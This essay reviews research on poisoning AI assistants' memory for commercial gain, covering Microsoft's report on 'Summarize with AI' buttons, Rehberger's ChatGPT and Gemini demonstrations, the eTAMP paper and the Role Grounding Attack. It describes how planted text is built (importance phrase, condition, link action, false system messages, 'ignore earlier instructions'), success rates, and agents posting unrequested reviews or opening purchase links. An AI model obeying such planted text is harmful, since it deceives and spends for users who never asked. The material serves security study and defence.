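Microsoft prints six anonymised examples of the prompts. Five are instructions to remember a site as an authority or a source to cite, and the sixth promotes a planning service as the leading platform for organising events. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store, such as a description of a sales platform and its features. A memory entry that labels a site trustworthy describes the site rather than the user's taste, but it could still affect a purchase if the site reviews running shoes and earns commission on them. The effect is probably weaker than that of a stored preference such as "prefers Brand X".

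Microsoft also worries about posts by people who had no part in the original campaign. Many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that treats a whole site as authoritative might give a stranger's comment more weight than it deserves. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no case of it.

Microsoft says the effects varied between assistants and over time. In multiple cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The report doesn't list which of the 50 prompts worked on which assistant.

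Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since the searches it recommends run in its own security product, Defender. This is some reason to be careful with words like "widespread", but little reason to doubt the counts. The searches are crude because they look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain any of seven words, including "remember", "memory" and "future". They would flag a harmless link with a prompt for comparing memory foam mattresses and miss a hostile one that avoided all seven words.

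### Free tools and a dispute about consent

Microsoft traced the prompts to ready-made tools, especially CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. The name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The marketer who invented the method had lost traffic from Google and hoped to gain some from AI assistants, according to Yesilyurt's *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (2025). He also offered a free link generator, which an earlier version of Microsoft's report named as a second tool.

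Yesilyurt had online shops in mind from the start. He suggested that a brand could run a campaign before Black Friday, with buttons in newsletters and on product pages, and QR codes on television. When customers clicked, their assistants would save the brand to memory and be more likely to cite it when asked for advice during the sale. This is memory poisoning aimed at purchases, at least when customers don't know what they are asking the assistant to save.

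There is little evidence that these buttons work. Yesilyurt showed screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but these don't show whether any assistant had stored his site. He conceded that few readers might click, and that the free version of ChatGPT might not be able to summarise a page from its address alone. A few days later, in *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), he instead put instructions for AI systems in a test page. This failed in ChatGPT, which used its search index and returned a different page. A button avoids that problem because its link contains the request to remember the site.

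Markee thinks the security researchers exaggerate. He says hundreds of bloggers have tried AI buttons and several companies sell or distribute plugins for them. He condemns hidden instructions that tell an assistant to prefer one site over its competitors. But he considers a visible request to remember a site closer to a bookmark, because it affects only the assistant's memory for the user who clicks, and that user can delete it.

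Markee's figures from one large food blog, Leite's Culinaria, suggest that readers mostly use the buttons for things other than summaries. They clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times for dietary changes and 745 times for a summary. Summaries made up about 8% of the clicks on these four features. He also says there is no evidence that the buttons make assistants cite a site more often at scale.

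The disagreement is partly about consent. One prompt Markee approves of asks for a summary of a fish recipe and tells the assistant to associate the site with expertise in seafood dinners "for future reference". That prompt would match Microsoft's search for suspicious links. The comparison with a bookmark seems fair if the button says "Remember this site". But when the button says only "Summarize with AI", the reader has agreed to a summary. The chance to read a long prompt in the input field is weak consent to the rest, and even weaker if the assistant runs the prompt as soon as the link opens.

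### Search-engine poisoning, adware and the ATLAS entry

Microsoft compares the practice with two older ones, search-engine poisoning and adware. Search-engine poisoning manipulates search results so that a site appears higher. Adware forces advertisements on users, for example through a browser extension they didn't knowingly install.

| | Search-engine poisoning | Adware | AI Recommendation Poisoning |
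|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A higher place in search results | Revenue from forced advertisements | A preferred place in an assistant's answers |
| Means | Links, citations, social media posts | Browser extensions, pop-ups, new tabs | Buttons and links with requests to remember |
| Where the change lasts | In the search engine | On the user's device | In the user's saved memories |

Planting recommendations in an assistant's memory has a similar aim to search-engine poisoning, but it persists more like adware. While a manipulated search result can reach everyone who searches, a planted memory stays with one user and keeps promoting the same company to her. It is probably harder to notice than adware, because the recommendation appears to be the assistant's own opinion, whereas a pop-up is visibly an advertisement.

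Microsoft also classes the practice under *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently by manipulating the context its language model works from. One branch concerns earlier messages in the same conversation. The other, *Memory*, concerns information that carries over to future conversations, and Microsoft's table lists this branch.

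The entry came from a collaboration with the security company Zenity that produced 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. It classifies the attack but doesn't measure how common or successful it is. A third-party copy from April 2026, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, still lists the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated", meaning that people have shown it in research or controlled environments. The copy may be out of date.

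### Earlier demonstrations on deployed products

The demonstrations began soon after OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described three ways to plant false memories, through connected apps, uploaded images and web browsing, in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red. In one test, he hid instructions in a shared Google document, and when the user referred to the document, ChatGPT followed them and saved false facts about her. The facts were absurd and easy to spot; ChatGPT recorded that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix, according to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*.

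Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, he reported a more alarming version, in which the planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to his server. OpenAI released a fix in September, but Rehberger pointed out in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that it only stopped the data from leaving, and that a website could still make ChatGPT store a false memory. OpenAI called prompt injection an area of ongoing research, according to CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*.

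For shopping, OpenAI had repaired the less relevant half. A seller who wants ChatGPT to favour a brand doesn't need to receive any data, only to get an entry stored. (ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2024, so these results may not hold for the current version.)

In 2025, Rehberger similarly planted long-term memories in Google's Gemini. Google had restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it processed untrusted material, such as incoming emails or shared documents, but Rehberger found a way around the restriction, according to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*.

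Also in 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a compromised web page to plant instructions in the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the instructions survived a restart and became part of the prompts that organised the agent's work in later conversations, where they made it silently leak the conversation history.

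After Microsoft's report, Cisco's Idan Habler described MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, in the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). The flaw had been disclosed and fixed by the time of the interview in April.

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an example much closer to shopping, which the security company Forcepoint published in August. Forcepoint's travel assistant read a web page with hidden text that promoted a fake booking service. The assistant stored the claim as a useful fact and later recommended the service to a user asking for travel advice. Unlike Microsoft's demonstration, this one ended in an actual recommendation, although Forcepoint set up the scenario itself and nobody booked anything.

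### Is the practice widespread?

Microsoft concluded from the scale and variety of the cases it found that the technique was "already widespread". Nine months later, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most examples came from researchers (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 2026).

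Both could be right, because they seem to be describing different people. Microsoft found businesses looking for customers and says none of them were hackers or scammers. Someone who tracks criminals might not count a recipe blog, or a software firm that promotes itself through a button, as an attacker. Markee's estimate that hundreds of bloggers have AI buttons fits Microsoft's description of a common marketing practice, though many of those buttons may not ask the assistant to remember anything.

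They may also mean different things by "use". Microsoft counted attempts, and a technique can be popular with marketers long before it works reliably, especially if the tools are free and nothing is lost when an attempt fails. The 31 companies seen in 60 days show that the idea had spread across industries, but 31 is a small number.

Successful cases would also be hard to find. Someone who loses money to a thief will probably notice and complain, but a runner who buys decent shoes from a shop that planted a recommendation has nothing to report, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence here than it would be for theft. A better test would be to sample people who clicked these buttons, check their saved memories with their permission, and compare what their assistants recommend with and without the planted entries. Microsoft is better placed than most to try this because it can already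 identify some of the clicks and runs one of the assistants.

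## Product pages that trigger actions on another site later

A shopping agent reads sellers' pages as it works, so text on a product page can get into its memory during an ordinary purchase, without the click that a "Summarize with AI" button needs. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pennsylvania State University and Amazon Web Services, tested whether such text can make the agent act on a different website in a later task. Unlike MINJA, the attack, called eTAMP ("Environment-injected Trajectory-based Agent Memory Poisoning"), works when every user has a separate memory, and the attacker never sends the agent a request.

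### From a controller skin to a Reddit review

In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to buy the cheapest Xbox controller skin with Batman elements. One page the agent views belongs to a malicious seller, who has hidden instructions in the product description. The agent finishes the purchase normally, and its trajectory memory keeps the raw record of the task, including the seller's text. Days later, the user asks the agent to research good games on Reddit. Both tasks concern gaming, so the memory system retrieves the shopping record as useful background. The agent then follows the seller's hidden instruction to promote the skin on Reddit and posts a favourable review that the user never requested.

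The planted text has three parts: a phrase that makes the text seem important, a condition, and an action. The condition is something the agent can observe, such as the address of the target site, so the agent has no reason to act while it is still in the shop. The action is always to open a particular link.

Zou and colleagues write the attacker's problem as choosing a text x to

maximise Pr[g ∈ Traj(π, T_B, E_B, m_A)]

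subject to Eval(Traj(π, T_A, E_A(x))) = Eval(Traj(π, T_A, E_A))

T_A and T_B are the first and second tasks, and E_A and E_B are the websites where they take place. Traj is the sequence of pages and actions when the agent π carries out a task, m_A is the memory of the first task, and g is the action the attacker wants. The first line is the probability that the agent performs g during the second task. The second line requires the first task to turn out the same with or without the planted text, so that the user has no reason to inspect the memory.

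The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, in product descriptions or forum posts. The attacker knows roughly which sites agents visit and what actions they can take, but not what a particular user will ask for, when the user will ask, or what else the agent's memory contains.

A planted command is more powerful than a false preference because it can make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request. It is also easier to recognise, because an instruction to open a link on another website does not look like an ordinary profile entry the way "Prefers Brand X" does.

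### Why a permission for one site doesn't stop it

Restricting an agent to the site it needs for its current task can limit the damage from a hostile page. If a product page told the agent to post on Reddit at once, this restriction would block the post. With eTAMP, however, the agent stays within its permissions. It only reads the page and stores a record of it while in the shop, and it opens Reddit later, when the user sends it there.

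The argument seems right for permissions that only name websites. A permission that also named the type of action would do better in the Reddit example, because the user asked for research and the agent would not need to post anything. It would help less if the second task were itself a purchase. Zou and colleagues make this case by reasoning and didn't test agents that had such restrictions. (A later section discusses separating memory by site, which would keep the shopping record out of the Reddit task altogether.)

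### The experiment with 280 pairs of tasks

The experiments used WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks on locally hosted copies of websites. Zou and colleagues chose a shop, a forum with content from Reddit, and a classified ads site. The agent received a text version of each page with numbered buttons and links, and could take up to 15 steps.

The researchers first ran the tasks without any attack and noted which products, posts and listings the agent saw. They then used an embedding model to compare these items with the wording of tasks on the other sites, and paired the tasks that matched best. This gave 84 pairs from Reddit to the classifieds site, 93 from Reddit to the shop, and 103 to 106 from the shop to Reddit, depending on the model. For each pair, they placed the record of the first task in the conversation before the second, as if a memory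 system had just retrieved it.

An attack succeeded if the agent opened the attacker's link at any step of the second task. The Reddit link already contained a five-star review, the shop link added a product to the cart with express checkout, and the classifieds link was a similar purchase link. The agent therefore never had to write a review or work through a checkout, and the success rate doesn't measure completed orders. A real shop might well show a confirmation page before placing the order. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *WebTrap* that a simple injection hijacked browser agents less often when the attacker's goal took several steps, so the rates for a full purchase would probably be lower.

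Zou and colleagues tried three kinds of planted text. The plain command says it is important, tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions, and applies as soon as the agent is about to do anything on the target site. The false system message claims that the previous task ended in an error and presents the link as a way to recover. The trouble trigger resembles the plain command but applies only if clicks, typing or pages stop working properly. The researchers tested it on both normal sites and sites they had deliberately disrupted.

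The table gives the percentage of task pairs in which the agent opened the link.

| Model | Plain command | False system message | Trouble trigger, normal site | Trouble trigger, disturbed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
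| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract lists 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, but only the GPT-OSS-120B figure comes from a site that worked normally. On normal sites, GPT-5-mini never exceeded 4.6%. The wording also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 followed the plain command in 1.8% of pairs and the false system message in 22.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B was more susceptible to the plain command. A seller who doesn't know which model visitors use would have to guess which wording to plant, or plant several versions.

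Zou and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily more secure. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that capability makes models less secure. Without an attack, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B each completed 17% of tasks, yet the false system message worked in 22.3% of pairs on one model and in none on the other.

The planted text almost never took effect during the first task. In tests of four models, this happened once in 283 tasks with Qwen3.5-122B and the false system message, twice in 282 with Qwen3-32B and the plain command, and not at all in the other combinations. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-5.2, the model most responsive to the false system message, because of the cost.

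They also tried a simple safeguard on GPT-5.2, repeating the user's request with every page instead of only the first. It didn't help, and the success rate of the false system message rose from 22.3% to 25.2%.

### How often the agent opened a purchase link

For shopping, the pairs that begin on Reddit and end in the shop matter most. The seller, or someone working for the seller, plants the text in a forum post, and the agent reads it during another task. When the user later asks the agent to shop, the agent opens a link to buy a product the user didn't ask for. The next table shows success rates by direction for the main combinations that Zou and colleagues broke down this way.

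| Model and planted text | Reddit to shop (purchase) | Reddit to classifieds (purchase) | Shop to Reddit (review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, trouble trigger, disturbed | 26.9 | 13.1 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain command | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.2, trouble trigger, disturbed | 31.2 | 32.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2, false system message | 12.9 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, plain command | 11.8 | 2.4 | 40.0 |
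| Qwen3.5-122B, trouble trigger, disturbed | 12.9 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, false system message | 6.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, trouble trigger, disturbed | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The highest rate in the shop was 31.2% (29 of 93 pairs), for GPT-5.2 on a disturbed site. The same model's rate on a normal site was 12.9% (12 pairs). GPT-5-mini has the highest overall rate in the paper, mainly because it opened the review link so often. On normal sites, it never opened a purchase link in response to the plain command or the false system message.

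Zou and colleagues suggest that some agents post reviews more readily than they make purchases because less is at stake. That fits GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B but not GPT-5.2, which opened purchase links more often than review links when the site was disturbed. With the false system message, GPT-5.2 opened the purchase link on the classifieds site in 36 of 84 pairs, although the site worked normally. Zou and colleagues don't explain this rate, which is the highest for a purchase link in the breakdown.

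A confirmation step like ChatGPT Wallet's should stop most unrequested orders, but it does nothing about a fake review.

### Dropped clicks and garbled typing

Zou and colleagues disrupted a site with a program they call Chaos Monkey, after a Netflix tool that deliberately causes failures to test how well a system copes. During the second task, the program blocked 40% of the agent's clicks, reversed every scroll, and used a fixed rule to replace the letters in everything the agent typed. An agent that worked out what was happening could still finish, and the researchers raised the limit from 15 steps to 37 to give it a fair chance.

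The success rate of the trouble trigger rose from 3.6% to 32.5% with GPT-5-mini, from 6.4% to 23.4% with GPT-5.2, and from 2.1% to 12.0% with Qwen3.5-122B. Zou and colleagues call this "frustration exploitation" and conclude that agents are much more susceptible to planted instructions when they run into difficulty.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise. The planted instruction was to open the link if clicks and typing failed, and Chaos Monkey made them fail. That condition would be met much more often even if the agent was no more willing to follow instructions than before. Telling the two explanations apart would require also running the plain command, which doesn't mention trouble, on the disturbed sites, and the paper reports no such test.

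The longer runs also gave the agent more opportunities. Suppose it has the same small chance p of opening the link at each step. Over n steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5-mini took 7.7 steps on average without the disturbance and 17.7 with it. By this formula, the extra steps alone would raise its rate from 3.6% to about 8%, far below the observed 32.5%. For GPT-5.2, they would raise it to about 12%, roughly half the observed rate. But for GPT-OSS-120B, which went from 8.7 steps to 21.1, they would raise it to about 14%, almost exactly the observed rate. This calculation is rough because the chance probably varies from step to step. Liu and colleagues report that browser agents become easier to hijack as they navigate deeper, so the extra steps would raise the rate by more than this formula predicts.

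The smaller rises don't mean much. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 3.2% to 3.9%, but an appendix table gives its rate on normal sites as 5.3% instead of 3.2%. If the table is right, the disturbance lowered the rate.

An agent on the real web would rarely find every scroll reversed and every word garbled. *StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of web agents, also makes clicks and text input fail at random, but lets researchers adjust how often. Running eTAMP at several failure rates would show whether an occasional dropped click is enough. A seller of controller skins can't normally make Reddit malfunction, so he would have to wait for the agent to encounter errors he didn't cause.

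The agents rarely identified the problem. A language model judged their reasoning and found an explicit diagnosis, such as a remark that typed text was coming out garbled, in 7.4% of GPT-5.2's disturbed runs, 2.1% of Qwen3-32B's and 1.1% of GPT-5-mini's. Zou and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 was more aware of the problems and more vulnerable. But GPT-5-mini was the least aware and had the largest rise, so awareness probably explains little.

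### Did the resistant models notice the text?

A model can also avoid an attack because it misses one sentence in a long record. Zou and colleagues tested for this by asking five of the models to find the false system message in the full record and copy out its link. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B did so every time, Qwen2.5-72B in 98.9% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 42.5% and GPT-OSS-120B in 6.7%.

The paper attributes the attack's low success rates on the two Qwen models to safety training, since both could find the text. It attributes GPT-OSS-120B's "apparent immunity" to poor recall, but this doesn't fit its own results. GPT-OSS-120B found the false system message in 19 of 282 records but followed it in 14.5% of pairs, or about 41. The recall test must have understated what the model took in, perhaps because the model returned empty answers, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

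The first claim is also uncertain. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), a study of where planted instructions work best, GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 81.3% of the failed attacks and explicitly refused it in 0.7%. The newer GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8%. A model that finds a sentence when asked to look for it may still overlook it during another task, and overlooking an attack is a less dependable protection than recognising it.

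### How the test conditions affect the rates

The chance that a planted text leads to the attacker's action in a given later task is roughly

s × r × a

Here, s is the chance that the agent's record contains the text, r is the chance that the memory system retrieves that record for the later task, and a is the chance that the agent then opens the link. The main experiments measured a and set s and r to 1.

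Zou and colleagues set s to 1 by inserting the text into finished records of the first task. They also let four models browse freely, without the disturbance, and the agents came across the text in 58.5% to 77.7% of tasks. With the plain command on GPT-OSS-120B, the overall success rate fell from 19.5% to 13.5%. It was 17.9% in the runs where the agent had seen the text, so inserting the text seems to be a fair substitute for having the agent encounter it. If GPT-5-mini came across the trouble trigger about as often as the other two texts, its success rate would fall from 32.5% to somewhere between 20% and 25%. Even that range is too high for a real seller, who has one listing among thousands, because the researchers planted the text on a page the agent had visited in an earlier run.

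They set r to 1 by pairing related tasks and supplying the record themselves. They argue that a real memory system would retrieve it anyway because the tasks resemble each other. It might, but a real memory also holds many other records, and the system sometimes retrieves the wrong ones. In a case from *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, none of the retrieved entries matched the time the user had asked about, and the agent followed one of them to a plausible but incorrect article. The pairing therefore probably overstates the risk for any single task.

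It may understate the risk over the life of the record, because the system can retrieve the record again and again. With the 12.9% for GPT-5.2 in the shop on a normal site, and invented values of 0.7 for s and 0.3 for r, the chance of success in one later shopping task is under 3%. If the record contains the text, the chance of at least one success in ten such tasks is about 33%, assuming independent attempts, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.33, or about 23%. But a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, which would lower this figure.

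In the pairs that end in the shop, Zou and colleagues also chose the promoted product from those the agent would meet in the second task. A real attacker has to promote whatever he sells, and the agent may find a link to it less relevant. The format of the memory may also have helped the attack. The old record appeared as earlier turns of the same conversation, with the page text in user messages. The same model might be more cautious if the system labelled the record as pages from another site. The position of the planted text probably made the attack less effective. *Where You Inject Matters* found that planted instructions were more effective near the end of the content, close to the agent's next action. In eTAMP, everything from the second task so far comes between the planted text and that action.

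The agents also performed poorly without any attack. None completed more than 17% of its tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B completed only 3.5%. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. An agent that often gets stuck will meet the trouble trigger's condition more often, even on a normal site, and one that wanders has more chances to open the wrong link. But a better agent might also be better at carrying out a planted instruction. Few people would let an agent with this record shop for them, so the rates for agents that people use could be considerably higher or lower.

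The agents also had no filter for planted instructions. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEMORY Wins All* that such filters readily detect web content that explicitly tells an agent what to do, as eTAMP's texts do. They have a reason to stress this, since they propose a rival attack that uses comments without instructions, but a filter would presumably catch at least the cruder eTAMP texts.

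Zou and colleagues didn't test consolidated memory, which could change the result more than any of these. A summary such as "bought a Batman controller skin" would drop the command and its link, but one that kept the command could make it look like the user's own standing instruction.

### Other studies of web agents' memory

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest work is *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which cites eTAMP and tests five memory systems that process and retrieve entries in their own way. The agents worked through office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with one shared memory. In four of the five systems, text planted for one kind of task sometimes made the agent carry out the attacker's action during another kind, though less often than during the intended kind. This makes it less likely that eTAMP's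 effect depends entirely on raw records or on retrieval by hand, but the tasks didn't include shopping, so the purchase rates remain unconfirmed.

*MemVenom* (2026) describes another attack on web agents, which uses memories that combine text and images. It divides the attacker's task into two problems, getting the agent to recall the memory reliably and making that memory outweigh everything else when the agent chooses its next action. eTAMP's main experiments tested only the second.

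Zou and colleagues' claim that eTAMP is the first attack to cross both sessions and websites without direct access to memory holds only in a fairly narrow sense. In 2024, Rehberger used a web page to plant a lasting memory in ChatGPT. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on ElizaOS, a financial agent, in which planted text entered a shared conversation history and affected later interactions with other users. The newer parts of eTAMP are the use of one person's own memory, the delay until the agent reaches a different site, and success rates for both across six models.

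## Another person's preference stored as the user's own

In October 2026, Bu, Shen and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications described the Role Grounding Attack in *Is it my preference?* One agent publishes a conversation in which its user states a preference. A second agent reads the post and stores the preference in memory as its own user's. The planted texts in eTAMP are commands, so a filter has a fair chance of catching them, but the text in this attack contains no command and need not contain a false statement.

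The attack takes place on platforms where agents share experience, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent might read there that a search tool worked well and remember this for later tasks.

### How "the user" changes its meaning

A principal, in this paper, is any person or agent that takes part, directly or through an agent. Role-to-principal grounding is the step of working out which principal a word like "user" refers to. Bu and colleagues write ω(a) for the person whom agent a serves and ρ for the function that maps a role to a principal. In its ordinary chats, an agent can rely on a default:

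ρ(user) = ω(a) and ρ(assistant) = a

The default fails when the agent reads somebody else's chat. If agent a* publishes a conversation with its own user, "user" means ω(a*) to every reader. To get this right, a reader has to identify the publisher first and then ask whom the publisher serves:

user in the quoted chat → user of the publisher → user of a* → ω(a*)

A memory system that skips these steps and applies the default arrives at ω(a), its own user.

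Suppose the owner of shop X has an agent, and the runner's agent reads one of its posts in March.

| Stage | What the text says | Whose preference it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted chat | The user prefers shop X for running shoes | The shop owner's |
| Whole post | The shop owner's agent introduces the chat as one with its owner | The shop owner's |
| Memory entry | "The user prefers shop X" | The runner's |
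| Request for shoes in May | The same entry, without the post | The runner's |

The shop owner presumably prefers his own shop, so the post is true. The memory entry repeats the post's words correctly, but "the user" now refers to someone other than the owner.

The attack relies on a post that attributes the preference to the agent's owner rather than to the agent, and that places the preference inside a quotation, away from the sentence that says who is talking. When the researchers removed either element, the memory system Mem0 attributed more than 92% of its entries correctly, compared with 18% for the full attack. Mem0 can therefore handle a plain report of another person's taste. The attack also worked when the post used a requirements sheet, a delivery report or a repost of the owner's notes instead of a chat. With these formats, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the attacker's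 tool for 51% to 100% of requests.

### Five hundred requests for a tool

Bu and colleagues built a platform that imitates Moltbook. The victim's agent first read discussions that included the attacker's posts, then handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and the weather. For each request it chose among several tools, one of which belonged to the attacker. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of five memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, Hindsight, MemOS and LangMem) and six models, and repeated each test 15 times. Every post carried a label identifying its publisher, which stayed attached while the memory systems wrote and retrieved entries.

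They renamed the tools and edited the descriptions so that, without an attack, each tool would be equally likely to be chosen. A small check with ten tools per group roughly supports this. Over 22 shopping requests, one tool received 32% of the choices, and no tool in the other groups exceeded 23%. With so few requests, at least one of the 50 tools would reach 32% about one time in five even if all were equally likely to be chosen.

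In a second version of the attack, the post, which may still be true, also contains a preference for more accurate results. The attacker's tool has an optional field for personal data, and its description claims, as a pretext for collecting that data, that filling in the field makes results more accurate. The attack succeeds if the agent both chooses the tool and enters the data.

For comparison, the researchers ran three older attacks. The first makes a tool's name and description more appealing. The second, which I'll call hard-sell advertising, exaggerates the tool's merits and criticizes its competitors. The third is the sleeper memory poisoning of Pulipaka and colleagues, which plants a false memory about the user through content the agent reads.

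On average, the Role Grounding Attack steered 92.37% of tool choices and obtained personal data in 69.57% of cases. The table shows each model's percentages, averaged over the five memory systems.

| Model | Tool choice, Role Grounding | Tool choice, hard-sell advertising | Tool choice, sleeper poisoning | Data leaked, Role Grounding | Data leaked, sleeper poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3 | 28.5 | 67.1 | 85.1 | 44.3 |
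| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4 | 45.3 | 74.9 | 87.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.2 | 93.2 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.0 | 81.9 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.9 | 95.7 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 90.5 | 99.7 | 62.2 | 46.9 | 33.6 |

Hard-sell advertising in a tool's description, which leaves the user's memory untouched, steered more tool choices than the Role Grounding Attack in 11 of the 30 combinations, including nine of the ten with GPT-5.6 models. The gap was widest with Hindsight memory, where GPT-5.6-Luna chose the attacker's tool for 68.0% of requests after the Role Grounding Attack and 94.0% after advertising. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 75.2% and 99.2%. Milder changes to names and descriptions also steered more choices than the attack in these two cases, at 84.0% for Luna and 90.0% for Terra.

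The advertising is easier to spot. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a security reviewer, flagged it in all five groups and flagged all the sleeper poisoning posts. It passed all the Role Grounding posts, but it also passed the milder descriptions, so Role Grounding isn't the only attack that escapes this kind of review.

For personal data, sleeper poisoning did better in four combinations, three of them with Mem0. The leakage rates seem to depend a good deal on the setup. With GPT-5.6-Luna and Mem0, the rate was 47.2% in the main test but 70% to 90% in a separate test of four kinds of data. Bu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

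### What the result means for shopping

The paper gives no separate success rate for shopping, but if the five groups were equally large, the attack on tool choice must have worked for at least 62% of shopping requests on average. It failed for only 7.63% of all tool choices, and even if all of those failures were shopping requests, they would make up about 38% of the shopping group. The same reasoning sets no useful lower limit for leaked data, because the failures there outnumber the shopping requests.

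The 92% is also only the rate at which agents consulted the attacker's tool, which in this group was a fictional product search. Whoever runs such a tool could put certain products first, leave out rival shops or earn a commission, and the agent would then compare only what the tool returned. But the agents in this experiment never chose a product or placed an order, and a user might reject a poor offer. Consulting the tool is an earlier step than any of the purchase links in eTAMP.

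All the agents had also read the attacker's posts. An agent that only shops has little reason to visit Moltbook, but a general assistant that shops and also learns from other agents might well visit it. Forwarded emails and customer reviews that quote a chat might cause the same confusion, but the researchers didn't test them.

### Where the owner disappears

Bu and colleagues followed 125 attack posts through three of the memory systems to find where the mistake happens. This table shows how the stored entries attributed the preference, in percent.

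| Memory system | To the victim's user, attacker not mentioned | To the victim's user, attacker mentioned | To the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 18.3 |
| A-MEM | 75.7 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Hindsight | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's later choice of tool depended heavily on whose preference the entry appeared to record. When the agent retrieved an entry that credited its own user and left out the attacker, it chose the attacker's tool 93% to 95.6% of the time. When the entry named the right owner, the rate was 8% to 9%, about what chance would give with ten tools. This suggests that the model choosing the tool followed what looked like its own user's wishes and was not easily swayed by a stranger's taste. The error was already in memory when the model made its choice.

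The researchers also had the memory systems label whether "user" in each new entry meant their own user or someone else. A-MEM and Hindsight labeled every entry as their own user's, and Mem0 did so for 92.4%. This suggests that the systems misread the post rather than just wording the entry badly, although a system might choose the label to fit the sentence it has just written.

### The same mistake without an attacker

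In ordinary use, memory systems often lose track of who said what. In *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations among several people, the best memory system answered only 46.0% of questions correctly, though not all its errors were about who said what. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) pooled ten conversations in one store and asked about speakers who shared a name with someone else. In 54.3% of cases, the retrieved material included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner lowered this to 30.1%. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) points out that a shared voice assistant can also save one person's information in another's profile if it matches a voice to the wrong person.

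An assistant can also store its own suggestion as the user's preference. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of histories in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, which the user accepted in one history and ignored in the other. The agent should later act on the arrangement if the user accepted it and ask if the user ignored it. Across four models and four memory systems, no combination got both right in more than 23% of pairs. If a shopping assistant suggests always using shop X and the runner changes the subject, the assistant may treat the suggestion as her instruction in a later session.

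Memory writers can get simple cases right, however. In a small test in *HabitusMem* (2026), two of them each recorded ten gifts, and all 20 entries correctly identified the item as a birthday gift for the user's sister. A present for the runner's nephew may therefore be less of a problem than a quoted chat, at least if she says who it is for.

### Why a label on the document isn't enough

Provenance usually records where an entry came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a record with the entry's content, source, level of trust, history of changes and risk labels, and a flag for outside material. No field records whose preference it is, so the entry about shop X could have an accurate source, a low level of trust and the correct flag, and still say "the user prefers shop X".

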